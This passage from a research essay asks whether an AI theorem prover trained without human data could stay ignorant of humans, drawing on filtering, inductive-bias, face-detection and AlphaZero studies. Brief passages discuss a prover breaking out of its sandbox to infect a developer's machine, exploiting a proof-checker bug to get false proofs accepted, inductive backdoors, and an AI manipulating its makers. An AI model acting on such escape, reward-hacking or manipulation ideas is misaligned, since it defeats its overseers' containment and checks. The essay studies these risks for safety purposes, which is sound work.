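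Later work supports this reading. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks on Google's Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion weights. Adding a single fixed vector to the network's internal activity wherever the code name appeared worked at least as well as fine-tuning. They hypothesise that the original model already represents, say, Tokyo internally, and that fine-tuning steers the code name towards that representation. The explanation is incomplete, because separate training runs produced quite different vectors for the same function. But if it is broadly right, the model's weights already contained nearly everything it could output about the hidden city before fine-tuning.

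Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, controlled the model's existing knowledge directly by fine-tuning GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. One of them, Pangolin, always answered in German. The fine-tuning data contained no examples of the chatbots talking. When the researchers gave the model a conversation with replies in German and asked its name, it often answered Pangolin. It mostly failed to name the other two, and models that were not trained on the descriptions named none of them.

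A trace can also prompt a model to use much more knowledge than the trace contains. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. In conversations unrelated to birds, the model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The bird names contain no information about telegraphs, but the model had already learned about the period, and the old names were enough to evoke it.

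So the same trace poses very different risks in different models. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lacked only one part of biology, so they had plenty of related knowledge to connect a stray hint to. A prover that starts from bare axioms has no knowledge of people that a hint could evoke. But, like Park's network, it could already have much of the structure and lack only the explanation.

### Learning a withheld skill from everything around it

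Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how much of a missing skill a model can build from the rest of its data, mainly using replies to check in chess. A player whose king is under attack, or "in check", must move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack. They trained networks of 9.7 million to 163 million weights only on games in which no check occurs, about 9% of the games in their collection. They then showed each network the first check in games it had never seen.

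When at least two replies were legal, the networks gave the player's actual move the highest probability among them in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for networks trained on all kinds of games. Picking a legal reply at random would have matched the player's move 29% of the time, and picking the legal reply that is most common in general would have matched it 40.5% of the time. Filtering out every example of the skill made almost no difference on this measure.

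This measure is generous because it compares only the legal replies. The networks trained without checks gave 45–52% of their probability to legal moves, compared with 85–91% for the fully trained networks. Marosi and Antal also devised a stricter test, which used pairs of positions and two moves, one legal only on the first board and the other legal only on the second. A network that ignored the board would never get both right. The networks trained without checks gave the legal move the higher probability on both boards in 65% of pairs at the smallest size and 78% at the largest, while the fully trained networks did so in 93–97%.

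Much of the skill probably came from a related rule. A player may never make a move that leaves their own king open to capture, whether or not the king is already in check, so every game without a check contains many examples of people obeying this rule. In a related experiment, Marosi and Antal stopped a network from learning to predict moves in positions where the rule mattered. This reduced the other data's contribution to its replies to check by 63%. Removing random positions instead reduced it by 19% or 33%, depending on how many they removed.

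The skill was also patchy, and a little extra training completed only part of it. The researchers trained one of the networks on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which no piece can block. Its probability of a legal move against other knight checks rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 39% to 35%, the same change as after training on ordinary moves.

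### What it costs to supply the missing part

In most of their experiments, Marosi and Antal withheld skills by a milder method, letting the network read the relevant moves or characters without learning to predict them. Later they let it learn from them and measured the *acquisition cost*, the amount of training it then needed to gain the skill. They expressed this as a share of the tokens that a same-sized network needs to reach the same level from random weights.

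In chess, the most advanced networks needed at most 0.10–0.78% of those tokens. This range excludes 50 preparatory steps that restored the optimizer, the part of the training program that uses running averages to decide how far to move each weight. Those steps contained none of the withheld material, but somebody would still have to run them. Including them raises the total to between 3.1% and 7.5%, which is still a large reduction.

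A network that has trained for a long time might learn any new rule quickly. To test this, Marosi and Antal made a control rule by shuffling the move labels in a fixed way, so that each correct reply to check became some other, arbitrary move. Networks starting from random weights needed the same number of tokens, to within 6%, to learn the real and shuffled rules. The trained networks needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the shuffled rule as the real one. They had therefore learned something specific to chess that made the real rule easier to learn, although they had never practised that rule.

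So even rapid improvement specific to one skill need not be the recovery of hidden knowledge. Networks that had learned to answer checks before the skill was suppressed improved even faster. From the same starting performance, networks that had never trained on the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens.

Low scores did not show how little training the skill would take to learn. The clearest case is a network trained on molecules written in SMILES, a notation that represents them as strings of characters. A digit marks where a ring of atoms opens, and the same digit later marks where it closes. Without training on the closing digits, the network gave the right one a probability of 0.0004, and usually wrote another atom instead. After two training steps with the closing digits restored, the probability was 0.36. Those two steps contained about 65,000 characters, of which only about 3,400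 would have been closing digits.

Marosi and Antal compared pairs of runs from a set of 207 that began with scores near the bottom of the scale. The starting scores correctly predicted which run needed less training for 53% of the pairs, while guessing would be right for about 50%. A tester who measured only the starting score would have learned almost nothing about how readily a model would learn.

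A better predictor was how well an unfiltered network of the same size performs the skill at the point in its training when it predicts everything else as well as the filtered network does. If it performs the skill correctly with probability q, its log odds are ln(q / (1 − q)). The further these are above the log odds of the target level, the less training the filtered network needs. This gap, the *logit distance*, put 85% of the pairs in the right order. Each extra unit reduced the training needed about tenfold in chess and in ordinary web text, and about fourfold for molecules. To use this measure, a developer would have to train the unfiltered network, which could defeat the purpose of filtering.

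The largest experiments used language models with 7 billion weights. For one model, the researchers filtered out 97% of the text about Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for an unfiltered model. When they restored the missing text, the model closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Before this extra training, 18% of the Rust programs it wrote compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After a further 500 million tokens of mixed text, the figures were 37% and 41%.

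The 2.1% figure understates how much Rust text the model needed, because the model had already read the 3% of Rust text that the filter missed. Including that text, closing half the gap took 28% of the Rust text that the unfiltered model had needed. The result shows how quickly a model trained on imperfectly filtered data can catch up, not how quickly it can learn a subject it has never seen. In 11 of 12 smaller models trained without any documents on Rust, on astronomy or in Chinese, closing half the gap took 1.9–7.5% of the usual material on the subject.

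### Falling behind while becoming cheaper to teach

As training continues, a filtered model can fall further behind an unfiltered one on the missing skill while becoming cheaper to teach. This sounds contradictory, but Marosi and Antal explain both trends with one relation. Suppose a model keeps a fraction f of the examples of a skill. For a given chess position, its odds of choosing a legal reply over one that leaves the king under attack are

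odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0),

where odds(1) belongs to a model that kept every example and odds(0) to one that kept none, at the same level of general progress. For chess, this predicted the performance of partly filtered models closely without any adjustment. Most of the other skills needed a correction fitted to the data.

Over one long stretch of training, the unfiltered chess network's odds of a legal reply grew fivefold and the filtered one's only 1.5-fold. If, for illustration, they began at 3 to 1 and 0.6 to 1, they would end at 15 to 1 and 0.9 to 1. The unfiltered network's chance of a legal reply would rise from 75% to 94% and the filtered one's from 38% to 47%, so the gap between them would grow even though both improved. If a tenth of the examples leaked through the filter, the formula gives final odds of 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 0.9, or about 2.3 to 1, which is a 70% chance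 instead of 47%.

The unfiltered network pulls ahead because it can combine examples of the skill with an improving representation of the board. The filtered network's representation has also improved, and it lacks only the step that turns this representation into a reply to check, so it has little left to learn when it is trained on examples. A fivefold rise in the unfiltered network's odds is about 1.6 units of logit distance. If each unit makes the skill roughly ten times easier to acquire, that rise would make it about 40 times easier.

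The missing step can be a small change to a model's weights. Marosi and Antal took the weight change that completed the skill at one point in a network's training and added it to later versions of the same network, without further training. At one network size, the change was 1.5% of the overall magnitude of the weights, and it raised the chance of a legal move to about 60% in every later version. Rathi and Radford saw the same two trends with their medical filters, as larger models fell further behind and needed a smaller share of their original training to recover.

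### How much of this applies to knowledge of humans

The results apply most directly to generic knowledge. A model can learn replies to check from other games because the same rule governs both. Similarly, a prover that has mastered game theory might need very few examples to learn how a rational opponent bargains, even if it scored zero on a test about bargaining. The same could be true of any regularity in how people write proofs, if the prover learned from human-written proofs.

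Contingent facts about humans are different, because a prover could become much better at algebra without becoming any better at inferring them. For the prover, such facts resemble the shuffled chess rule, which the networks learned far more slowly than the real one.

An experiment by Marosi and Antal shows that models can learn contingent facts from few tokens when the surrounding text is full of them. They stopped two models with 7 billion weights from learning to predict the names of countries' capitals, but the models still read sentences that named the capitals, as well as everything else on the web about France and Paris. When they later allowed the models to learn the names, the most advanced versions reached the target level with 1.8% and 1.1% of the usual tokens, and a shuffled list of capitals took 12 times as long as the real one. This does not contradict the previous point, because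 the text used to train a prover would not be full of such facts.

The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* also suggests that it matters how much related material stays in the training data. Marosi and Antal note that O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens of fine-tuning came to only 0.055% of the original training, whereas their own Rust model received up to 13%. That comparison understates how well the biology filter resisted fine-tuning, because all 300 million tokens were about the withheld subject, while only about 0.2% of the text in the Rust experiment was about Rust. A more likely reason for the difference is that Rust shares much of its grammar and logic with other programming languages, which the filter left in. Ordinary text contains less that closely resembles specialist facts about viruses, and a library of formal proofs would contain even less that resembles facts about human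 bodies.

It is harder to judge what a model could infer about humans from text that people wrote for other people. AlphaProof's training text must contain many units, variable names and word problems, and a model could connect these with each other and with whatever it learns later. None of these experiments measured how much a model could learn about humans from such traces.

Marosi and Antal's shuffled rule could be adapted to test whether the prover has learned anything about humans. Testers would list facts about humans in a form the prover can process, such as numbers of fingers, hours of sleep and years of life, then shuffle the numbers to make a second list. They would train one copy of the prover on each list. If the copy trained on the true list learned no faster than the other, the prover's earlier training had probably not helped it learn those facts. The shuffled numbers would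 have to be just as plausible to a learner that knew nothing about humans, or the true list might be easier to learn for an unrelated reason. The result would be evidence only about the facts on the list, and the copy trained on the true list would no longer be ignorant of them.

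## What does a learning system bring before it sees any data?

Two models trained on identical data can still reach different conclusions, because data alone never determine how a learner should treat a case that is not in the data.

Suppose two learning programs receive three points on a graph: (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). One looks for a formula of the form a + bx + cx², finds x², and predicts 9 at x = 3. The other joins neighbouring points with straight lines and extends the last line, which rises by 3 per step, so it predicts 7. Both fit the data perfectly. In fact the formula

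y = x² + k·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

passes through all three points whatever k is. At x = 3 it gives 9 + 6k, which can be any number at all. A fourth point would settle the value at x = 3 and leave the same freedom at x = 4.

Which answer each program gives depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some patterns over others regardless of the data. Every learner that generalises beyond its data needs one. A neural network's bias comes from its structure, its starting weights and the way training adjusts them.

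A bias alone carries no information about humans, since a preference for straight lines would suit Dalrymple's octopus minds just as well. But if someone picks the straight-line program because they already know that the right answer at x = 3 is 7, the program will give that answer, and an auditor who examines only the three points will find no sign of where it came from. The training record therefore has to cover the data, the design choices and what the developers based those choices on.

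### How much can a design choice carry?

The log₂ N limit on Cowsik and colleagues' choice of settings applies to any choice among N options, and a choice carries that much about humans only if facts about humans dictated it. The examples in this table are illustrations, not measurements:

| Where the choice enters | Example | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Network structure | Picking one of a million designs | 20 bits |
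| Settings | Picking the best of 1,000 combinations on a human task | 10 bits |
| List of tokens | 50,000 entries derived from human text | 1.4 million bits |
| Reward | 100,000 comparisons by human raters | 100,000 bits |
| Selection | Keeping the best of 64 finished models | 6 bits |

Network structure probably carries much less information than its limit, because developers make most decisions about it for engineering reasons such as speed. But it probably carries some. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, became popular because it translated human languages well. If developers chose it from eight serious candidates for that reason alone, the choice carried up to 3 bits.

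The information in a system's settings depends on the task developers use to tune them. If they tune a prover by counting the theorems it proves, the best settings depend on mathematics and the chosen theorems, and should contain almost no information about people. Tuning on English text could use more of the 10 bits, but those bits would mostly concern how predictable English is.

The list of tokens has a far higher limit, about 1.4 million bits for GPT-2. OpenAI made that list by starting with 256 basic symbols and performing 50,000 merges, each of which joined a common pair of neighbouring pieces and takes about 28 bits on average to specify. A person could learn a good deal about people from the list, since it includes common first names and even a Reddit username, "SolidGoldMagikarp". But the network receives only the number of each entry, so if the token for "mother" never occurs in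 the training text, its number is one unused number among thousands. The list does affect the network through the way it splits up the training text. A prover whose formulas used 500 of the merged entries would be exposed to roughly 14,000 bits of the list, mostly about English spelling. A developer could avoid nearly all of this by using single characters as tokens.

The reward can carry almost no information about what people prefer, as with pass-or-fail results from the proof checker Lean, or a great deal, as with human ratings. If a rater's choice between two answers matches the general preference 75% of the time, each comparison carries at most about 0.19 bits about that preference. A hundred thousand comparisons could carry up to about 19,000 bits, enough for a fairly detailed picture of what people approve of.

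Selection is easy to leave out of a record because it happens after training. Suppose developers who know what they want train 64 models and keep the one whose answers they like best. They can only select something that one of the models already has by luck. A model that guesses at ten independent yes-or-no facts has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, so a batch of 64 probably wouldn't include one that did. Repetition makes selection much more powerful. If each winner becomes the starting point for 64 new variants, a hundred rounds can carry 600 bits of information into the final model.

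The limits for structure, settings and one round of selection add up to 36 bits, less than five characters of ordinary text. A developer who wants an ignorant model should therefore worry much more about human ratings and borrowed token lists. This count assumes that developers chose from a known range of options. A programmer can also write facts about people directly into the code, and only reading the code would reveal them.

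### Networks that respond to faces without training on them

Small limits like these seem to conflict with the results of some experiments on human faces, which are the closest tests of what a design contributes. These experiments use *convolutional networks*, which process images by applying the same small filters at every position.

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet, a well-known network of this kind, random weights and did not train it. They showed it pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, and looked for *units*, the individual elements of the network, that responded more to faces than to the other pictures. On average, about 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer did so. These units also responded to new sets of faces, and responded less when the faces were upside down.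 A simple classifier trained on the units' responses to 40 faces and 40 other images could detect faces.

The same untrained, random networks also had units that preferred things other than faces. When Baek and colleagues tested 1,000 classes of object, they found selective units for 39 of them, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Classes with a simple, distinctive shape tended to have more units. A large random network computes so many different features of a picture that some happen to suit faces and others gazanias, so face-selective units need not reflect knowledge of humans.

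The researchers found the face units by showing the network pictures of faces. Specifying which 250 of the 43,264 units to use takes about 2,200 bits, and all of that information came from the test pictures. The random weights were set without any information about faces. The selection may also explain the upside-down result, since choosing units for their response to upright faces favours those that respond less to inverted ones.

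Training did not reliably strengthen the effect. When Baek and colleagues trained the network on an image collection with recognisable faces removed, its face units became less selective and its face detection got worse. Adding labelled faces to the training images improved both.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, were the most careful about keeping faces out of the training data. They started with ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. A face-detection program screened the images, then two people checked them and removed any with a human or primate face, a cartoon face or a face-like object. Xu and colleagues trained AlexNet on the remaining 662,619 images and compared it with an ordinary AlexNet.

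Two of the deprived network's channels (groups of units that share a filter) weakly preferred faces. They responded 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to the next-best category, compared with 3.63 times for the ordinary network. They responded about equally to upright and inverted faces, and the network as a whole represented faces much as it did other objects. Its features were still good enough for learning to identify people. After Xu and colleagues added new layers and trained them on photographs of 133 people, the deprived network identified 69.3% of new photographs correctly, slightly more than the ordinary network's 65.9%.

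Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, report stronger effects. Their networks were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to classify a face as a face when it was upside down. They also classified 13–20% of pictures of face-like objects as faces, compared with 5–7% of pictures of ordinary objects. The networks had first been trained only on objects, but before these tests Zhao and colleagues trained the final layer of each on 12,880 photographs of faces, so the networks they tested had some training on faces.

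It is also doubtful that the earlier training was free of faces. Zhao and colleagues used ready-made weights from PyTorch, a software library, and said they contained no knowledge of faces because ImageNet's managers had blurred the faces in its photographs. But the blurring dates from 2021, and Xu and colleagues had used ready-made PyTorch weights for AlexNet as their example of a network trained on faces. If the weights Zhao and colleagues used were also older than the blurring, they were trained on photographs with visible faces. A training record has to identify the exact version of the data used to produce the weights, since the same name can refer to both a version with visible faces and one with blurred faces.

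Zhao and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem. They trained their own networks on a smaller collection from which assistants had removed all images of people and, in one version, animals too. After the final layer was trained on faces as before, most of the networks showed the inversion effect. The response to face-like objects was weaker, and without animal images it was not statistically significant in two of the five networks.

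Face training is the most likely source of the inversion effect. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, say that earlier research found the effect in networks trained to identify faces but not in those trained on object categories. Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, trained 1,224 networks on between two and 300,000 face photographs. More face training widened the gap in performance between upright and inverted faces, because the networks got much better at upright faces but soon stopped improving at inverted ones.

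### Animals raised without faces

Biologists have tried similar experiments on animals, with conflicting results. *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (Sugita, 2008) describes infant monkeys raised for 6 to 24 months without seeing any faces. When the monkeys first saw photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces to other things and could tell individual faces apart. After a month of exposure to only one of the two species, they could readily distinguish only that species' faces.

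Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Carers raised three macaques by hand, wearing welding masks so that the monkeys would not see faces. Normally raised macaques develop *face patches*, areas of the brain that respond selectively to faces, within about 200 days. These three did not develop normal face patches, although their areas for hands, bodies and scenes were normal. When shown pictures containing both faces and hands, they looked more at the hands.

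Arcaro and colleagues also dispute Sugita's result, pointing out that neither the deprived monkeys' preference for faces over objects nor their ability to tell faces apart was statistically significant. However, *Face processing in animal models* still cites Sugita's monkeys as evidence of a hard-wired mechanism, along with a study of three-week-old macaques raised without faces.

Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, argue that the macaques' missing face patches don't rule out an inborn detector. It might lie deeper in the brain, consist of cells too scattered for a scanner to pick up, or have been damaged by the long deprivation. As evidence from other species, they note that human babies prefer face-like patterns within minutes of birth, and that their own group found neurons in young chicks that responded to such patterns although the chicks had never seen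 a face. These neurons responded much less when the pattern was upside down.

The evidence from chicks is the most convincing, because they can be tested before they have had much chance to learn. It supports an inborn detector for three dark spots in a triangle, which is much less than an ability to recognise individuals. The macaques suggest that more specialised face processing needs experience. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports that people blind from birth showed face-selective brain responses when they touched 3D-printed faces, which complicates this a little. But they could have learned about faces by touch, so the result shows only that sight isn't necessary.

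Even a fully inborn face detector in an animal would not show that a network with random weights has one, because the animal's ancestors went through a very long process of selection. In the simplest case, where one of every two offspring survives to breed, each generation can add up to one bit of information about the surroundings, so a million generations can add up to a million bits. A chick that has never seen a face descends from animals that survived partly because of how they reacted to faces. The closest equivalent in AI would be a model that developers had bred over many rounds, keeping the variants that dealt best with people. Such a model could have detailed knowledge of humans even if its training data contained nothing about them.

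### What a response to a face implies

A face unit in a random network responds strongly to faces, but it contains no information that faces exist. Similarly, a sieve with two-centimetre holes separates walnuts from peas without containing any information that walnuts exist. The face unit would respond in the same way to anything else with the right arrangement of light and dark.

Studies of monkeys' brains support this distinction. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) describes an experiment in which face-selective neurons responded to objects that look like faces, and kept responding after the researchers scrambled the pictures so that no face was visible. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports that researchers could predict this preference from the neurons' responses to images without any real or illusory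 faces. The features involved included the dark holes in a belt and the roundness of an egg yolk. Such features don't fully explain the responses of animals that have grown up with faces. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, monkeys' face cells at first encoded faces the same way as other objects, but switched to a face-specific code about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

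Unlike random weights, photographs of objects can carry information about people, even with no faces in them. People choose what to photograph, usually hold the camera level at about their own eye height, and put the subject near the middle. Chairs are sized for human bodies, and cup handles fit human hands. Xu and colleagues removed the faces but left all of this in. Their network may well have picked up information about people, but its weak response to faces is poor evidence of that, since untrained networks also had face units.

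These experiments therefore do little to weaken the claim that a model has no *stored contingent facts* about humans. Baek and colleagues' results nearly prove that a network can respond to faces without any such facts. The experiments do show some *generic knowledge*, but only of edges, curves and common shapes, which would not help a model outwit anyone. They also provide little evidence about *inference from hints*, because the researchers labelled the classifiers' training pictures to show which were faces or whose faces they were. Working out from a few unlabelled pictures that people exist would be much harder.

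These results do weaken the claim that the model is not *ready to learn* about humans. After Zhao and colleagues adjusted only the final layer, networks from their first experiment picked the right person out of 1,000 in 34% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Networks pretrained on the smaller collection averaged 20%. The other layers already computed features that distinguish one face from another. Neither Zhao's group nor Xu's measured how many photographs a network would need to learn to tell faces apart if all its layers started from random weights.

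This readiness is not specific to humans, since the features that suit faces also suit flowers and bowling pins. A theorem prover has no filters for edges and curves, so these results give no reason to expect it to learn faces quickly. Random weights and a clean record could rule out stored facts about faces in an image network, but 80 labelled pictures might still be enough to teach it to detect faces.

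## Could a model work out facts about humans from first principles?

An image network needs pictures of people to learn what they look like, but a powerful theorem prover might seem to need no such evidence. If it could deduce a description of its builders from axioms, it would know about humans even if its training data contained nothing about them.

### What reasoning can reach without evidence

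The conclusion of a valid proof is true wherever its axioms are true. The axioms of arithmetic would still be true in a world where Dalrymple's octopus minds had built the prover, but "my builders have ten fingers" would be false there. So no prover, however intelligent, could validly derive that sentence from those axioms.

The truths that do follow from axioms go well beyond numbers and shapes. They include the theorems of game theory and even some of the theory of evolution. Take a population in which each member has a trait value z, leaves w offspring and passes z on unchanged. The average trait in the next generation is the average of wz divided by the average of w. Subtracting the old average gives the change:

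Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how much the trait and the number of offspring rise together. If half the population has the trait and leaves three offspring each, while the other half leaves one each, the share with the trait rises from 50% to 75%. This is a simple form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection.

All such results describe what happens if creatures inherit differences that affect how many offspring they leave. A model that proved them would still need evidence to conclude that such creatures exist.

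The prover's own existence might be evidence about its builders. If it could reflect on its situation, it could conclude that something built it, that its builders can make computers, and that they want theorems proved. This would not help it tell which of the sixteen kinds of builder in the earlier example it had, because all of them fit that description. But it would know that it had overseers, which is the sort of generic knowledge that Garrabrant called scary.

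A reasoner can also be right about its builders without evidence about them. Suppose physics and evolution constrain intelligent life so tightly that twelve of the sixteen kinds end up with ten fingers. A reasoner that worked this out could guess ten and be right 75% of the time. The information bound allows this, because it limits only what training adds to what a reasoner could have expected beforehand. But nobody knows how tightly evolution constrains intelligent life, and a prover would first have to know the laws of physics, which do not follow from arithmetic.

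### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known case for expecting more from intelligence is *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140 on today's scale. One day the stars begin to flicker, one per second, in a pattern of bright and dim. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, having transmitted 4,194,304 bits. Ten years later, a similar message arrives.

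The message resembles a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. Neighbouring cells differ less in one direction than in the other, which doesn't fit people's first guess of a flat picture in four colours. Physicists eventually decide that the grid is a projection from a five-dimensional space. They use the second and third grids to work out how objects in that space move, and they predict the fifth almost exactly. The humans stand for an AI and the senders for its human overseers.

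Yudkowsky's story is meant to show that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He says it would be seriously considering the theory by then, though it might not yet prefer it to Newton's.

Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits to what a reasoner can learn from data. On average, one more bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version. A reasoner also can't learn about a quantity from a bit that is uncorrelated with it across the worlds the reasoner considers possible. Yudkowsky argues that these limits lie far above anything people achieve. But the third limit supports the claim that a prover trained from axioms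 is ignorant of humans, since theorems aren't correlated with the number of fingers their discoverer has.

The story also supports pure reasoning less than its moral suggests. The humans infer the senders' physics from a few grids, but they work out the senders' psychology only after millennia of frames. By then the frames show the senders moving objects and trying to teach a word for "rock". One commenter added that the humans could analyse the signal only because they had grown up in a world with far richer data. A prover that started from bare axioms would not have had that data.

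In April 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a reply. Titotal concedes that a superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few frames. From two frames in which the apple has turned slightly, it might infer that there are solid, three-dimensional objects. But each new frame soon adds less, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

The apple's fall also fits many theories. In a video taken at 30 frames per second, the first three frames give three heights, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the only trace of acceleration in them is

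y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁ = −a/30²,

which is about −1.1 centimetres for an apple near the ground. Newton's theory predicts that number, but so does a camera on an accelerating spaceship, or a floor that pulls on everything equally. As titotal points out, two apples falling side by side even look like evidence against Newton, because they don't move towards each other. The pull between them is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To explain the fall by masses attracting each other, the observer has to suppose that there is an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in view.

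titotal had also chosen the illustrations to make a point. The apple came from a computer animation and the grass from a graphics project, and neither program contained Newton's law or Einstein's. A superintelligence that deduced general relativity from those two pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

### Thinking of a theory and having grounds for it

This disagreement is partly about what the superintelligence is supposed to have achieved. Yudkowsky wrote that it would "invent" general relativity "as a hypothesis". titotal took this to mean giving the theory a decently high probability, and remarked that a monkey at a typewriter could write down the equations of gravity without having deduced them.

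Bayes' rule separates the two achievements. For Einstein's theory E and Newton's theory N,

P(E | frames) / P(N | frames) = [P(frames | E) / P(frames | N)] × [P(E) / P(N)].

The two theories' predictions for the apple differ by roughly a billionth of a centimetre, less than the width of an atom. No webcam could detect that, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the frames don't change the odds between the theories. Someone might still favour Einstein's theory because its equations are simpler, but that preference would come from a standard of simplicity rather than from the frames.

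Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses general relativity to distinguish three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction draws a rule from many cases, and abduction, the "jump" of the title, invents a new hypothesis to explain observations. Einstein had too little data to reach the theory by induction, and he could not have deduced its axioms because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models are good at induction and quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction.

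If Zahavy is right, a model trained only on mathematics is unlikely even to think of humans. A developer would be unwise to rely on that, because a later model might have the missing mechanism and because a computer can produce hypotheses without insight. A short program could print every set of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about its builders. One of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) sets would be entirely correct, but nothing would distinguish it from the others.

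A hypothesis formed in advance can still be useful once evidence arrives. If a reasoner gives the right description of its builders a probability of one in a million, about 20 bits of favourable evidence will raise that to even odds. A reasoner that has never thought of the description must also come up with it, which may take much longer. Thinking ahead can therefore help a model learn about humans faster once it has evidence, even though it supplies no facts about them.

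### A rock that any species could have filmed

The day *That Alien Message* appeared, readers began to debate a case closer to knowledge of humans: whether an AI could deduce human psychology from a video of a falling rock. A commenter called Nick doubted it, arguing that such a video seemed equally likely to come from any number of alien species, so it had no correlation with the species that made it. Fourteen years later, Dalrymple proposed essentially this lack of correlation as a condition for training data.

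Another reader, Marcello, answered with a list of clues that the video might contain:

- the strength of gravity on the planet
- the density of the air, from small deviations in the fall
- the planet's chemistry, from the look of the rock
- the construction of the camera, from flares in its lens
- the colours its makers can see, since the camera records red, green and blue
- the fact that they see at all, rather than finding their way by sonar.

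The last three are indirect traces of the builders. Cameras record three colours because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, and a species with four would probably want a different camera. Nick's premise was therefore too strong, because a video's format can carry information about the video's makers even when the footage shows an ordinary rock.

Other readers questioned how many of the clues an AI could use. One objected that Marcello was assuming prior knowledge of planets, minerals, optics and eyesight. Marcello replied that a reasoner could in principle try every possible body of background knowledge and keep the one that best explained a long enough video, but that nobody has the computing power. Much later, a commenter pointed out that a recording in three colours discards most of the spectrum, and that an ordinary video may be too coarse to show air resistance.

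Nick replied that the clues on the list would narrow the possibilities but leave a wide range of psychologies, even among oxygen-breathing species with three-colour vision on a planet of the same size. Nick thought an AI that wanted to manipulate its makers would therefore still not know how, but allowed that evolution might lead very different species to similar minds. Nick also doubted that an AI could deduce chemistry, unless only one set of physical laws was logically consistent.

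Under that second possibility, chemistry would follow from logic, so its facts would be necessary rather than contingent. This still wouldn't single out humans, because a universe with fixed laws could contain many inhabited planets. A reasoner that had somehow worked out the whole list of them would still need evidence to tell which planet it was on.

### The prover and the machine it runs on

A theorem prover's training data can contain even less than the rock video. In an online discussion of whether such a system could be dangerous, one participant argued that an AI that thinks only about mathematics needn't know that the real world exists, because nobody can deduce that from first principles. Another suggested training it on no data at all and asked whether anyone expected it to derive the physical world from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic.

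The opposing participant replied that the prover would run on real hardware. People can't keep computers secure against other people, and this system would be running on the machine meant to contain it. It could break out of its software and infect a developer's computer when the developer logged in to fix a fault, and it wouldn't need to know details such as the colour of anyone's shoes to do so. People would also have to communicate with it, and they would have to exchange a good deal of information if they wanted to understand its proofs as well as know which theorems were true.

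A program gets information about the hardware it runs on only where that hardware affects its results. Suppose developers stop every proof search after ten seconds and train the prover on the proofs it finds. The prover finds more proofs on a faster processor, so the training data depend on the processor's speed. Limiting the number of search steps instead would avoid this. Dalrymple's ban on clocks has the same purpose.

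The security objection still has some force, because breaking software may not require any knowledge of people. If the proof checker had a bug that let it accept false proofs, a prover rewarded for accepted proofs might find the bug by trial and error, learning something about the checker without learning anything about whoever wrote it. It is much harder to imagine a prover infecting a developer's computer without knowledge of networks and operating systems, which mathematics does not supply.

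The stronger objection is that communicating with people gives the prover new evidence. If people choose 1,000 theorems for the prover from a list of a million, each choice can carry up to 20 bits, for a total of up to 20,000. Most of this information would concern mathematics, but some would reflect what people find interesting or useful. The participant who defended the prover also agreed that adding computer code to its training would be riskier. Developers would first have to "dehumanize" the code by removing variable names and other clues to the physical world. The participant claimed only that such a prover would be safer than an AI that knew about computers and people, and did not think it could do much to save the world.

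### What AlphaZero worked out

AlphaZero, which trained without human chess games, is the best test so far of how much a network can derive from rules alone. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote another 116. They used linear probes to predict each concept's value from the network's internal activity.

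The probes found many of the concepts in AlphaZero. After 64,000 training steps, they accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. They could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. When the researchers estimated how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position, the values settled close to those that beginners learn from books.

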